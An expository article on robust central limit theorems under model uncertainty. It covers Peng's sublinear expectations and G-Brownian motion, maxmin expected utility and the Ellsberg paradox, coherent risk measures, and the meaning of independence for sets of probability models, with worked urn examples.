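# Robust central limit theorems under model uncertainty: sublinear expectations, G-Brownian motion and maxmin decision criteria

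## What does it mean to take an expectation over many probability models?

A robust central limit theorem describes the sum of many small random terms whose probability law is unknown. The analyst considers a set of candidate laws, without assigning them weights, and uses the largest expected value over the set. Economists call this situation ambiguity, while probabilists tend to call it model uncertainty. Much of the interest in the theory came from statistics and finance, where people have to make decisions based on quantities whose distribution is uncertain.

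### The classical theorems

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent random quantities with a common law, mean μ and finite variance σ², and let S_n be the sum of the first n. The law of large numbers states that the average S_n/n converges to μ. The central limit theorem describes the remaining error multiplied by √n. It states that (S_n − nμ)/√n converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean zero and variance σ². When μ = 0, this quantity is W_n = S_n/√n, and convergence in distribution means that the expected value of φ(W_n) converges to the expected value of φ(σZ) for every bounded continuous function φ, where Z is standard normal. The function φ is called a test function, and could be the payoff of a contract or a smoothed indicator of whether W_n exceeds 3. This formulation carries over to a set of models because the set has a largest expected value of φ(W_n), even though it has no single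 normal limit.

Coin tosses, dice rolls and measurement errors all lead to the same normal curve if their means and variances agree. Khoshnevisan (2005), in *Lecture Notes on Donsker's Theorem*, calls this a rudimentary "invariance principle", since the limit depends on the terms only through μ and σ². Statisticians rely on this result because it means that, for large n, a sample average lies within about 2σ/√n of the true mean roughly 95% of the time, whatever the population's distribution.

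The same rescaling turns a whole random walk into Brownian motion as n grows. Suppose μ = 0, and the height S_k/√n is plotted at time k/n for k = 0, 1, …, n, with straight lines joining the points. The change in height between times s and t is a sum of about n(t − s) terms divided by √n, so for large n it is nearly normal with variance σ²(t − s), and changes over separate stretches of time are independent. Brownian motion is the continuous process with these properties in the limit. By Donsker's theorem the entire path converges, so features other than the end point converge too. For example, when σ = 1, the highest point of the rescaled walk converges in distribution to |Z|.

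All of this assumes one probability law. Peng (2008) slightly overstates this in *A New Central Limit Theorem under Sublinear Expectations* by writing that the theorem holds only under "model certainty", because Lindeberg's version allows terms with different laws, and versions for martingales (processes with no predictable drift) allow some dependence. But each version still assumes a single probability measure, which supplies the variance to normalise by. If the variance is unknown and may change from one term to the next, the classical theorems leave the limit undetermined.

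### Upper and lower expectations

Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, gives a small example with a box of 100 balls, some white, some black and some yellow. The owner reveals only that there are as many white balls as black ones, and that this common number lies between 20 and 25. A player draws one ball and scores ξ = 1 for white, −1 for black and 0 for yellow. The chance p that the ball is not yellow is then somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5, and the expected value of a payoff φ(ξ) is

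(p/2)·(φ(1) + φ(−1)) + (1 − p)·φ(0).

There is one such number for each p. The largest of them is the upper expectation of the payoff.

In general, let 𝒫 be a set of probability measures on the same space of outcomes Ω, and write E_P for the ordinary expectation under P. The upper expectation of a random quantity X is

Ê[X] = sup { E_P[X] : P in 𝒫 },

where sup is the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever some model attains it. The lower expectation is the smallest value over the same set, and it equals −Ê[−X]. For the box, the upper expectation of ξ² is 0.5 and the lower one is 0.4. If X is a loss, a cautious person looks at Ê[X]; if X is a gain, the cautious figure is the lower expectation, and maxmin expected utility is the rule that ranks options by the lower expectation of their utility.

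In the same way, the upper probability c(A) of an event A is its largest probability under any model in 𝒫, and the lower probability is 1 − c(not A). Denis, Hu and Peng (2008) record in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* that enlarging an event never lowers its upper probability, and that the upper probability of a countable union is at most the sum of the upper probabilities. The two sides are usually not equal. In the box example, yellow has an upper probability of 0.6 and "not yellow" has 0.5, which add up to 1.1 because the two figures come from different possible contents of the box.

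With a single probability measure, probabilities and expectations determine each other, so a theory can start from either. With a set of measures, upper probabilities don't determine upper expectations, so Peng starts from expectations. Suppose the owner of a second box tells us that it holds 20 to 25 white balls and 20 to 25 black balls, but not that the two numbers are equal, as they are in the first box. Every event has the same upper probability for both boxes: 0.25 for white, 0.25 for black, 0.6 for yellow, 0.5 for "white or black", 0.8 for "white or yellow" and 0.8 for "black or yellow". Yet the upper expectation of the score ξ is 0 for the first box, where the game is fair, and 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 for the second, where it may not be.

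### Four axioms and the set behind them

Any upper expectation has four properties, for all random quantities X and Y in its domain:

- It is monotone: if X ≥ Y in every outcome, then Ê[X] ≥ Ê[Y].
- It preserves constants: Ê[c] = c.
- It is subadditive: Ê[X + Y] ≤ Ê[X] + Ê[Y].
- It is positively homogeneous: Ê[λX] = λÊ[X] for every λ ≥ 0.

A functional with these properties is a sublinear expectation. Subadditivity is the property that departs from the classical theory. The left-hand side of the inequality uses a single model, the one that maximises the expected value of X + Y, whereas the right-hand side may use one model for X and another for Y. If equality always holds, the functional is an ordinary linear expectation. The opposite extreme is the functional that returns the largest value of X over all outcomes. It dominates every other sublinear expectation and represents someone who rules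 out no model.

Adding a constant c to X raises Ê[X] by c. Multiplying X by a negative number swaps the upper and lower expectations, so Ê[−2X] is −2 times the lower expectation of X. The lower expectation, −Ê[−X], never exceeds the upper one, because 0 = Ê[X − X] ≤ Ê[X] + Ê[−X].

Conversely, by the representation theorem, any functional that satisfies the four axioms is the supremum of a family of linear expectations, even if its definition never mentions a set of models. The proof in Peng's book starts with a fixed X and defines I(aX) = aÊ[X] on its multiples, which is linear in a. I never exceeds Ê, because the two agree for a ≥ 0, and for a < 0 the bound follows from the inequality just derived, −Ê[X] ≤ Ê[−X]. The Hahn–Banach theorem then extends I to a linear functional E on all random quantities, with E ≤ Ê everywhere and E[X] = Ê[X]. If Y ≥ 0, then E[Y] = −E[−Y] ≥ −Ê[−Y] ≥ 0, so E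 is monotone, and a similar argument gives E[c] = c for every constant c. E is therefore a linear expectation, and repeating the construction for every X produces the whole family.

So a person who accepts the axioms has accepted a set of models, whether or not they think of it that way. That set is not unique, because adding all mixtures of its models changes no upper expectation. The expected value under a mixture lies between the expected values under the models it combines.

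### When the models are genuine probability measures

The linear expectations given by the Hahn–Banach theorem need only be finitely additive. Modern probability theory also requires countable additivity, which means that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive "uniform distribution" on the whole numbers can violate this by giving each number probability zero and the full set probability one.

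Suppose Ê satisfies a continuity condition: Ê[X_i] falls to zero whenever the quantities X_i decrease to zero at every outcome. Then each E in the family has the same property, and by the Daniell–Stone theorem it is integration against a countably additive measure. The condition is sufficient for countable additivity but not necessary. For example, let 𝒫 consist of the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … and let X_i be the indicator of the numbers from i upwards. Every measure in 𝒫 is countably additive and X_i decreases to zero, but Ê[X_i] = 1 for all i, because X_i has expectation 1 under the point mass at i.

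For the distribution of a single random quantity, or of finitely many together, Peng shows that the condition holds automatically in his framework. His space of random quantities contains all their powers, so every moment has a finite upper expectation. Let continuous functions φ_i of at most polynomial growth decrease to zero. On a bounded range |x| ≤ N they do so uniformly. Beyond N, φ_i(X) is at most φ₁(X)|X|/N, whose upper expectation is small when N is large. A finite upper mean alone would not be enough for this argument, as an example from Denis and colleagues shows. Their n-th model puts probability 1/n on the value n and the rest on 1. The upper mean is 2, but however high a level is set, the value n contributes 1 to the mean in every model with n above that level.

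Whole paths need a separate argument, based on compactness. On a complete separable metric space, such as the space of continuous paths, Denis and colleagues prove that Ê satisfies the continuity condition for bounded continuous functions exactly when the set of measures is relatively compact. This means that for every ε > 0, one compact set of paths has probability above 1 − ε under every model. Hu and Peng (2009), in *On the Representation Theorem of G-Expectations and Paths of G-Brownian Motion*, give an elementary proof that a weakly compact family of ordinary probability measures represents the upper expectation behind G-Brownian motion, the counterpart of Brownian motion when the variance is uncertain. Readers can therefore ignore finitely additive probability in nearly everything that follows.

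### Mean and variance intervals

Classical limits depend on a mean and a variance. Under a set of models each of these becomes an interval. The mean interval of X is [μ̲, μ̄], with μ̄ = Ê[X] and μ̲ = −Ê[−X]. When every model gives X mean zero, the variance interval is [σ̲², σ̄²], with σ̄² = Ê[X²] and σ̲² = −Ê[−X²]. (Peng uses the same formulas when the mean is uncertain, though they then bound the second moment and not the variance proper.)

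X has no mean uncertainty if μ̲ = μ̄, that is, if all the models agree on its mean. Quantities of this kind restore some of the lost additivity. Subadditivity gives Ê[X + Y] ≤ Ê[X] + Ê[Y]. Applied to X = (X + Y) + (−Y), it also gives Ê[X] ≤ Ê[X + Y] + Ê[−Y]. Together,

Ê[X] − Ê[−Y] ≤ Ê[X + Y] ≤ Ê[X] + Ê[Y].

If Y has no mean uncertainty, meaning that −Ê[−Y] = Ê[Y], then Ê[X + Y] = Ê[X] + Ê[Y], however X and Y depend on each other. Adding Y shifts the expected value under every model by the same constant, so the largest expected value shifts by that constant too. Proofs of the central limit theorem use this fact repeatedly to discard terms that have mean zero under every model.

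Now take a step X that equals +σ or −σ with equal chances, where σ is either 1 or 2 and nobody knows which.

| Quantity | Mean if σ = 1 | Mean if σ = 2 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X² | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ∣X∣ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| X² − 3∣X∣ | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The mean interval is the point 0 and the variance interval is [1, 4]. Since X has no mean uncertainty, adding 5X to X² leaves the upper expectation at 4. The last row shows that the gap in subadditivity can be wide. The upper expectation there is −2, while those of X² and −3|X| are 4 and −3, which add up to 1. Reaching 1 would require σ = 2 for the square and σ = 1 for the absolute value in the same draw.

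The variance interval does not determine the set of models. If σ can be any number from 1 to 2, the first three rows stay the same, but the lower expectation of X² − 3|X| drops to −2.25, at σ = 1.5. The details of the set therefore matter for a single step. The robust version of the old invariance question is whether they still matter for the sum of a thousand steps.

### Where the idea came from

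Fang, Peng and colleagues (2017) trace the definition of Ê in *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations* to Peter Huber's 1981 book on robust statistics, the study of procedures that still work when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. Huber called it the upper expectation and proved the representation theorem for finite Ω. Peter Walley's 1991 treatise on imprecise probabilities uses the name "upper prevision". In finance, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath arrived at the same axioms in 1999, apparently without knowing of Huber's theorem. They wanted a rule for how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position X, and their "coherent risk measure" is Ê[−X].

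Shige Peng, a mathematician at Shandong University, came to the subject from stochastic analysis. In 1997 he introduced the g-expectation, which is defined by a backward stochastic differential equation and can describe Brownian motion with an uncertain drift. Models that differ only in drift assign probability zero to the same sets of paths over a finite horizon, so one reference measure can serve for all of them. Uncertain volatility was harder to handle because the volatility can be computed from a continuously observed path, so the paths that are typical for σ = 1 have probability zero under σ = 2. As Denis and colleagues explain, no g-expectation can dominate an upper expectation over a set of models with different volatilities. To handle this case, Peng dropped the reference measure and took the sublinear expectation as the primitive object. He then defined a "G-normal distribution"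 through a nonlinear heat equation and built G-Brownian motion on it.

The ordinary normal distribution matters in probability because sums converge to it, but the G-normal distribution had so far come only from an equation. *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem under Nonlinear Expectations* (Peng, 2006) proved that both classical limit theorems have counterparts under a sublinear expectation, and that the limit in the central limit theorem is G-normal. Peng proved this for terms with mean zero under every model, a variance interval bounded away from zero and a finite third moment.

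## Why would anyone rank choices by their worst expected value?

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, for a prize worth 10 units of utility. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Daniel Ellsberg proposed this thought experiment in 1961, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) review the large experimental literature that followed. The pattern is common in bets for gains. It is less clear for losses, and in some experiments people prefer the unknown odds.

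No single probability distribution fits these choices. Preferring red over black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red). A different utility function doesn't help, because every bet pays either the prize or nothing. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, a state in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both bets in the second pair win, so the possibility of yellow should not affect either choice.

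A set of probabilities does fit. Let q be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has 2/3 − q.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Black | 10q | 0 | 6.67 |
| Red or yellow | 10(1 − q) | 3.33 | 10 |
| Black or yellow | 20/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Someone who ranks the bets by their lowest expected utility prefers red to black (3.33 against 0) and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" (6.67 against 3.33), as most people do. A much smaller set would give the same ranking, as long as it contained values of q both below and above 1/3. For example, a person who is sure that there are between 29 and 31 black balls makes the same choices.

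### The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler

Statisticians already knew the rule. In 1950, Abraham Wald recommended minimax procedures for problems in which the experimenter has no prior distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler later derived the rule from conditions on preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989.

They use a framework due to Anscombe and Aumann, in which people choose between acts. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. For the urn the states are the three colours, and a bet on red assigns the prize to red and nothing to the other two. To mix two acts half and half, one tosses a fair coin in each state between the lotteries that they assign to it. A constant act assigns the same lottery to every state, so its odds don't depend on anything unknown. The axioms are:

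- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Certainty independence.** The person prefers f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f with a constant act h to the same mixture of g with h.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- **Monotonicity.** If f assigns a lottery at least as good as g does in every state, f is at least as good as g.
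- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all acts.

Certainty independence covers only mixtures with constant acts because mixing with other acts can hedge, as in the urn example. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected utility of 0. A coin toss between them gives an even chance of the prize whenever the ball is not red, so its expected utility is 3.33 whatever the value of q. The bets hedge each other because a model that is bad for black is good for yellow. Uncertainty aversion allows for this gain, but the classical independence axiom rules it out by letting h be any act. Under that axiom, someone who prefers red to black must also prefer a coin toss between red and yellow to one between black and yellow, although the lowest expected utilities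 are 1.67 and 3.33. Mixing both acts with the same constant act provides no hedge, so it should not change their ranking.

The theorem states that a preference satisfies the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u on lotteries and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of finitely additive probability measures such that the person ranks each act f by

min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C }.

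The function u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If non-degeneracy also holds, C is unique. Convexity removes the non-uniqueness noted in the previous section, because a closed convex set contains all mixtures of its members.

The proof constructs a sublinear expectation. On constant acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives u. By continuity and monotonicity, every act f has an equally good constant act, whose utility we take as the value of f. Monotonicity also implies that this value depends only on the utilities a(s) = u(f(s)) in each state s, so we can write it as I(a). Certainty independence gives I(λa) = λI(a) for λ ≥ 0 and I(a + c) = I(a) + c for every constant c. If I(a) = I(b), uncertainty aversion gives I(½a + ½b) ≥ ½I(a) + ½I(b). If I(a) > I(b), we add the constant I(a) − I(b) to b, apply the same inequality,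 and subtract half that constant from both sides. Doubling the result gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). Therefore −I(−a) satisfies the four axioms of a sublinear expectation, and a separation argument close to the earlier Hahn–Banach step produces C.

### A change of sign

The maxmin value of an act is the lower expectation of its utility. If Ê is the upper expectation over C, this value is

min { E_P[u(f)] : P in C } = −Ê[−u(f)].

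Suppose a person with utility function u will receive the normalised sum W_n. The maxmin value of W_n is −Ê[−u(W_n)], so any limit theorem for Ê[φ(W_n)] that covers φ = −u also gives the limit of this value. If the person is risk-averse, u is concave and the test function −u is convex.

A bank supervisor who uses a coherent risk measure makes the same calculation with money in place of utility. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed these measures as a capital rule in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, start from the set of positions that the supervisor accepts. The risk ρ(X) of a position with uncertain net worth X is the smallest amount of cash that must be added to make the position acceptable. For a coherent measure, ρ(X) = Ê[−X], as the previous section noted. This is the lower expectation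 of X with its sign reversed, so a supervisor who prefers positions with smaller ρ is a maxmin decision maker with u(x) = x. For other utility functions, Föllmer and Weber note that −ρ(u(X)) replaces the classical E_P[u(X)].

For example, suppose that with the same urn, position X gains 4 if the ball is black and loses 2 otherwise, while Y gains 4 if it is yellow and loses 2 otherwise. The expected value of X is 6q − 2, which is −2 at worst, so ρ(X) = 2, and by symmetry ρ(Y) = 2. Together they gain 2 on black or yellow and lose 4 on red, so their combined expected value is exactly 0 under every model. The joint position therefore needs no capital, although the separate positions need 2 each.

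Value at Risk, the measure that banks use most often, can penalise diversification. It accepts a position if the probability of a loss stays below some level, say 5%. Two independent loans that each default with probability 4% pass this test separately but fail it together, since the probability that at least one defaults is 7.84%. Coherent risk measures avoid this problem, but they assume positive homogeneity, so an acceptable position remains acceptable even when multiplied by a million. Föllmer and Weber find this questionable from a financial point of view and prefer convex risk measures, which drop the assumption.

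### How much caution?

If C allows every q from 0 to 2/3, a bet on black is worth nothing however large the prize. The person would take a guaranteed penny over a bet on black for a million. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, seek conditions under which behaviour that almost satisfies independence lies close to expected utility. They show that their theorems can't give this approximation for maxmin, because maxmin values scale with the stakes. If all payoffs grow a thousandfold, so does the gap between the values of bets on red and black.

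The original bet on black is worth zero only because C includes a model with no black balls, and the axioms do not require C to contain every model that the person can imagine. Someone who thinks that there are 20 to 40 black balls values the bet at 2.22, against 3.33 for red. The rule also uses the worst expected value, not the worst outcome, so under the original C a bet on "red or yellow" is worth 3.33 even though it may pay nothing.

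Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of a 2009 article, doubt that such caution belongs in a theory of rational choice. They argue that in ordinary life the other side of a bet often knows more than we do or can influence the odds, as when we buy a used car. Caution then makes sense, and the minimum over C is the value of a bet against an opponent who sees the bet and then picks the model. In the laboratory nobody can change the odds after the bet, so in their view subjects who stay cautious are misapplying a good habit. This explains the urn choices about as well as maxmin does, and we cannot tell from the choices alone which account is right.

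A sharper test uses three prizes. Act A pays 10 on red, 0 on black and 5 on yellow, while act B pays 0 on red, 5 on black and 10 on yellow (all in units of utility). For the full set C, the lowest expected utility of either act is 3.33, and the two values stay equal for any range of q centred on 1/3. Maxmin therefore ranks the acts equally, although the unknown proportion affects the lower prizes in A and the higher ones in B. Chen and Schonger, in *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, study a choice of this kind, due to Machina, for which maxmin and three rival theories all predict indifference. Subjects in their three experiments instead preferred the act with the ambiguity at the low outcomes. This counts against maxmin as an exact description of behaviour, but perhaps not against its pessimism in particular. Chen and Schonger show that independence is enough to produce the indifference,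 and they find that indifference is associated with consistent choices in Allais problems, which involve only known odds.

### Information or taste?

If the amount of caution depends on C, it matters where C comes from. Suppose someone knows only that there are 0 to 60 black balls but bets as if there were 20 to 40. They may have dismissed the extreme proportions as far-fetched, or they may take all the proportions seriously but be less cautious than the full set would require. Both explanations lead to the same choices, and therefore to the same C.

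Gilboa and Schmeidler allow C to be either the set of subjective priors of someone with too little information to settle on one, or the set of distributions possible in a statistical problem. In the second case, their axioms yield Wald's criterion. In *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures*, Chen and Epstein (2020) likewise allow the set to be subjective or objective. Nehring (2016) objects to approaches that treat ambiguity as a matter of taste. He argues that a representation such as the minimum over C may suggest a psychological explanation, but purely behavioural data cannot establish anything beyond behaviour. Ambiguity aversion then tends to obscure ambiguity itself.

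Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, offers a way to measure the set of probabilities that a maxmin decision maker considers for a single event. A person divides lottery tickets between the event and its complement. Each ticket on the event counts as k tickets if it happens, and each ticket on the complement counts as 1 − k tickets if it doesn't. Someone with a single probability p puts all the tickets on one side unless 1 − k = p. A maxmin decision maker who allows any probability from a to b can hedge by putting a share 1 − k of the tickets on the event, which leaves them with k(1 − k) of the original number whether or not it happens. This hedge is their best choice exactly when 1 − k lies between a and b, so varying k reveals both ends of the interval.

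In a small laboratory experiment, Schmidt's subjects perceived almost as much ambiguity about the German stock exchange and about another player's move in a prisoner's dilemma as about the Ellsberg urn. Their perceived ambiguity about the urn fell after they saw further draws from it, as one would expect if the interval reflects information. The method does not fully answer Nehring, because it still measures the C of the representation. It recovers the whole interval only if we assume that the person follows the maxmin rule, and it generally gives only inner bounds for the variational and smooth models that Schmidt also considers.

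Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose a different criterion, based on how C changes. They would call something a belief only if nothing but new facts can change it. They argue that sets of priors can meet this condition only if they lead to inconsistent plans.

### Reversed plans and refused information

Suppose a person receives 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they learn this and then bet on red or black for the same prize. At the start, they plan to bet on black, because that plan amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", worth 6.67, while a plan to bet on red amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", worth 3.33.

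They then learn that the ball is not yellow. Applying Bayes' rule to every model in C gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected utility is now 3.33 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so they switch to red. The payment on yellow had hedged the bet on black, but it no longer does so once yellow is ruled out.

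If people don't foresee this switch, they can harm themselves. When offered the bet on "red or yellow" for free or the two-stage arrangement for a fee of 0.1, they pay the fee, because they value their plan at 6.57, and then they change their minds. They end up with "red or yellow" minus 0.1, which is worse in every state than the bet they turned down. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi (2009) agrees that such behaviour is not rational.

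Those who do foresee the switch face another difficulty. If they can choose between red and black before hearing whether the ball is yellow, they choose black and secure 6.67. If they wait for the news, they will choose red, which they now value at 3.33. They therefore refuse free information, and would even pay up to 3.33 to avoid it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician should be embarrassed to prefer not to look at the data.

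Siniscalchi replies that the options differ in more than information, because choosing early also commits the person to black. With a binding plan they would value the two options equally, since the news wouldn't affect what they do. He then makes the information useful by changing the choice to one between a ticket on "red or yellow" and a ticket on "black". Without news, the better ticket is worth 3.33. With news and a binding plan, the person could take "black" when the ball is not yellow and "red or yellow" when it is, which is worth 6.67. Without the binding plan, they take "red or yellow" in both cases, which is worth 3.33. The information therefore adds 3.33, all of which is lost when the person cannot commit.

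Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They say it makes sense for a smoker to throw away cigarettes because the craving is physiological, whereas a model of an urn is a mental construct that its owner can revise. Siniscalchi answers that the owner has already had the chance to revise it. If people have thought through their preferences and kept them, a critic who calls the result irrational is expressing a personal taste. This defends the behaviour as coherent, but it will not reassure someone looking for advice, who still loses the benefit of useful information.

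Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable because a theory cannot fully combine the three things that Siniscalchi's title refers to: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism (choices after the news depend only on what can still happen) and dynamic consistency (people carry out the plan that they judged best at the start). The people in the examples above give up dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff instead give up consequentialism by letting the updated set depend on the original plan.

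Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the drawback of that approach with an investment. The person initially gets nothing if the ball is yellow, but can pay S to raise that payoff to 10. Later, if they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they bet on red or black. If S = 3, the best plan is to pay and bet on black, which is worth 3.67, against 3.33 for not paying and betting on red. If S = 4, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on red. So a person who learns that the ball isn't yellow chooses black if they have paid and red if they haven't, even though the same bets are available. Hanany and Klibanoff's method justifies black by discarding the models with q below 1/6, but only when the person has paid. Siniscalchi points out that dependence on the past is the whole purpose of the method, although he shares some of the critics' misgivings about it.

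The remaining option is to restrict the sets of models. Epstein and Schneider update every model by Bayes' rule and prevent reversals by requiring C to be rectangular for the order in which information arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that people still need to know what to do when information arrives in some other order. The Ellsberg set, for example, is rectangular if the person first learns whether the ball is red, but not if they first learn whether it is yellow.

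## What do "independent" and "identically distributed" mean when the model is uncertain?

The central limit theorem concerns a long sequence of terms, so a set of models must describe both the individual terms and how they are related. In the earlier example, a step equals +σ or −σ with equal chances, where σ is 1 or 2 and nobody knows which. If a second step of the same kind follows, its σ may be the same as the first or different, and may even depend on whether the first step went up or down. The phrase "independent and identically distributed" settles all of this for a single probability model, but for a set of models it has several possible meanings, which lead to different upper expectations even for a sum of two terms.

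### Identical distribution

In Peng's definition, X and Y are identically distributed if

Ê[φ(X)] = Ê[φ(Y)] for every test function φ.

Applying this to −φ shows that the lower expectations agree too. If the set contains only one model, X and Y have the same law, as in the classical theory. Otherwise they share only the uncertainty about their laws. Two steps can be identically distributed even though σ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, as long as both values were possible for both steps.

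Two steps can have the same mean and variance intervals without being identically distributed. As the first section showed, a step whose σ is either 1 or 2 has the same intervals as one whose σ can be any number from 1 to 2, but some test functions have different sublinear expectations under the two.

### Independence has a direction

Y is Peng-independent of X if, for every test function φ of two variables,

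Ê[φ(X, Y)] = Ê[v(X)], where v(x) = Ê[φ(x, Y)].

To compute the right-hand side, we first hold X fixed at x and find v(x), the upper expectation of φ(x, Y) over the models for Y. We then take the upper expectation of v(X). With a single model, this is ordinary independence. Fang and colleagues note that the definition suits situations where X is realised before Y and the uncertainty about Y stays the same afterwards.

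The order matters, as an example of Peng's shows. Let X and Y be two of our steps, and consider XY². Suppose first that Y is independent of X. For a fixed x, let v(x) be the upper expectation of xY². If x is positive, σ = 2 gives the largest value, so v(x) = 4x. If x is negative, σ = 1 does, so v(x) = x. The average of v(X) is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 if X = ±1 and (8 − 2)/2 = 3 if X = ±2, so Ê[XY²] = 3. If instead X is independent of Y, the upper expectation of Xy² is 0 for every fixed y, because X has mean zero under every model. So Ê[XY²] = 0.

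In the first case, the size of Y can depend on the sign of X, which can make the product positive on average. In the second case, Y comes first, so its size cannot depend on X. The order doesn't matter if every model makes X and Y constants, with X anywhere in one interval and Y anywhere in another, because both calculations then give the largest value of φ(x, y) over all pairs.

A sequence is i.i.d. in Peng's sense if each X_{i+1} has the same distribution as X₁ and is independent of (X₁, …, X_i). Reversing the direction of independence gives a different condition. *A Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* (2022) defines a backward version, in which each term is independent of the terms after it.

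It also matters what the law of Y can depend on. Peng considers a case in which Y is a function of a random quantity ξ and an unknown parameter θ. For a concrete version, let X and ξ be two fair tosses with values ±1, and let Y = θξ with θ anywhere between 1 and 2. Imagine an opponent who picks θ to make the expected value of φ(X, Y) as large as possible:

- If the opponent picks θ before either toss, the upper expectation of XY² is 0.
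- If the opponent sees X first, they pick θ = 2 after +1 and θ = 1 after −1, which gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.
- If the opponent sees ξ as well, XY² still gives 1.5, but Y itself now has an upper expectation of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

The formula for Y to be independent of X holds when the opponent sees X, whether or not the opponent also sees ξ. Peng writes that independence requires the opponent not to see ξ, but seeing ξ instead changes the kind of step, because Y no longer has mean zero. For a fair step of unknown size, the size may therefore depend on earlier outcomes but not on the outcome of the step itself.

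### Three sets of models for a sequence

There are at least three natural ways to extend the uncertainty about σ from one step to many:

- The **one-law set** has a single unknown σ, which is the same at every step.
- The **product set** allows a different σ at each step, but each model fixes the whole list of values in advance.
- The **adaptive set** allows σ at each step to depend on all earlier outcomes.

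Each set contains the one before it. For two steps, the sets contain 2, 4 and 8 models. The last contains 8 because an adaptive model specifies one σ for the first step, one for the second step after a gain and one for the second step after a loss. For ten steps, the counts are 2, 1024 and 2¹⁰²³.

To see the difference, consider the upper expectation of S₂³, where S₂ = X₁ + X₂. Expanding the cube gives

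S₂³ = X₁³ + 3X₁²X₂ + 3X₁X₂² + X₂³.

In all three sets, each step is symmetric given the past, so the only term of S₂³ that can have a nonzero expected value is 3X₁X₂². In the one-law set and the product set, the size of the second step, σ₂, doesn't depend on X₁. The expected value of that term is then 3σ₂²·E[X₁] = 0, so the upper expectation of S₂³ is 0 for both sets.

In the adaptive set, we can choose size 2 for the first step, then size 2 after a gain and size 1 after a loss. This model has four equally likely outcomes:

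| First step | Second step | S₂ | S₂³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4 | 64 |
| +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | −3 | −27 |

The average is 36/4 = 9, and no other model in the set gives a higher one. A larger second step raises the expected cube after a gain and lowers it after a loss, so the rule for the second step is the best possible. With a first step of size 1, the same rule gives only 4.5.

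Other quantities give other comparisons.

| Quantity | One-law set | Product set | Adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper expectation of S₂² | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Upper probability that S₂ = 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upper expectation of S₂³ | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The sets can also lead to different limits for W_n, as the next section shows.

Only the adaptive set satisfies Peng's definition. The one-law set fails because X₁ reveals σ, so after a first step of +2 the second step must also have size 2. The product set fails even though the first step leaves the uncertainty about X₂ unchanged, since σ₂ can still be 1 or 2. *The Independence under Sublinear Expectations* (2011) describes independence in just these words, but the product set gives X₁X₂² an upper expectation of 0, whereas Peng's formula requires 3. The formula takes the worst law of X₂ separately for each value of X₁, and no model in the product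 set combines these choices. So unchanged uncertainty is not enough for independence, and the set must also contain models that do combine them.

### Rectangularity and iterated expectations

Epstein and Schneider (2003) state this property in general form in *Recursive multiple-priors*. We can build a new model by using one model in 𝒫 for the law of the first outcome and, for each possible value x of that outcome, a model Q_x in 𝒫 for the conditional law of all later outcomes. Q_x may differ from one x to the next. The set 𝒫 is rectangular if it contains every model built this way, at the first step and at every later one.

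The product set is not rectangular. If the first step has size 2, and we continue with the model of sizes (2, 2) after a gain and the model of sizes (2, 1) after a loss, we get the model that produced the average of 9, which is outside the product set. The adaptive set is rectangular, because joining its models never creates a next-step law other than σ = 1 or σ = 2. It is the smallest rectangular set that contains the product set.

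Epstein and Schneider assume that all models agree on which histories are possible, so that every conditional law exists. Our step violates this assumption, because a step of size 2 is impossible if σ = 1. The adaptive set avoids this problem because we define it directly by the laws the next step can have after each history.

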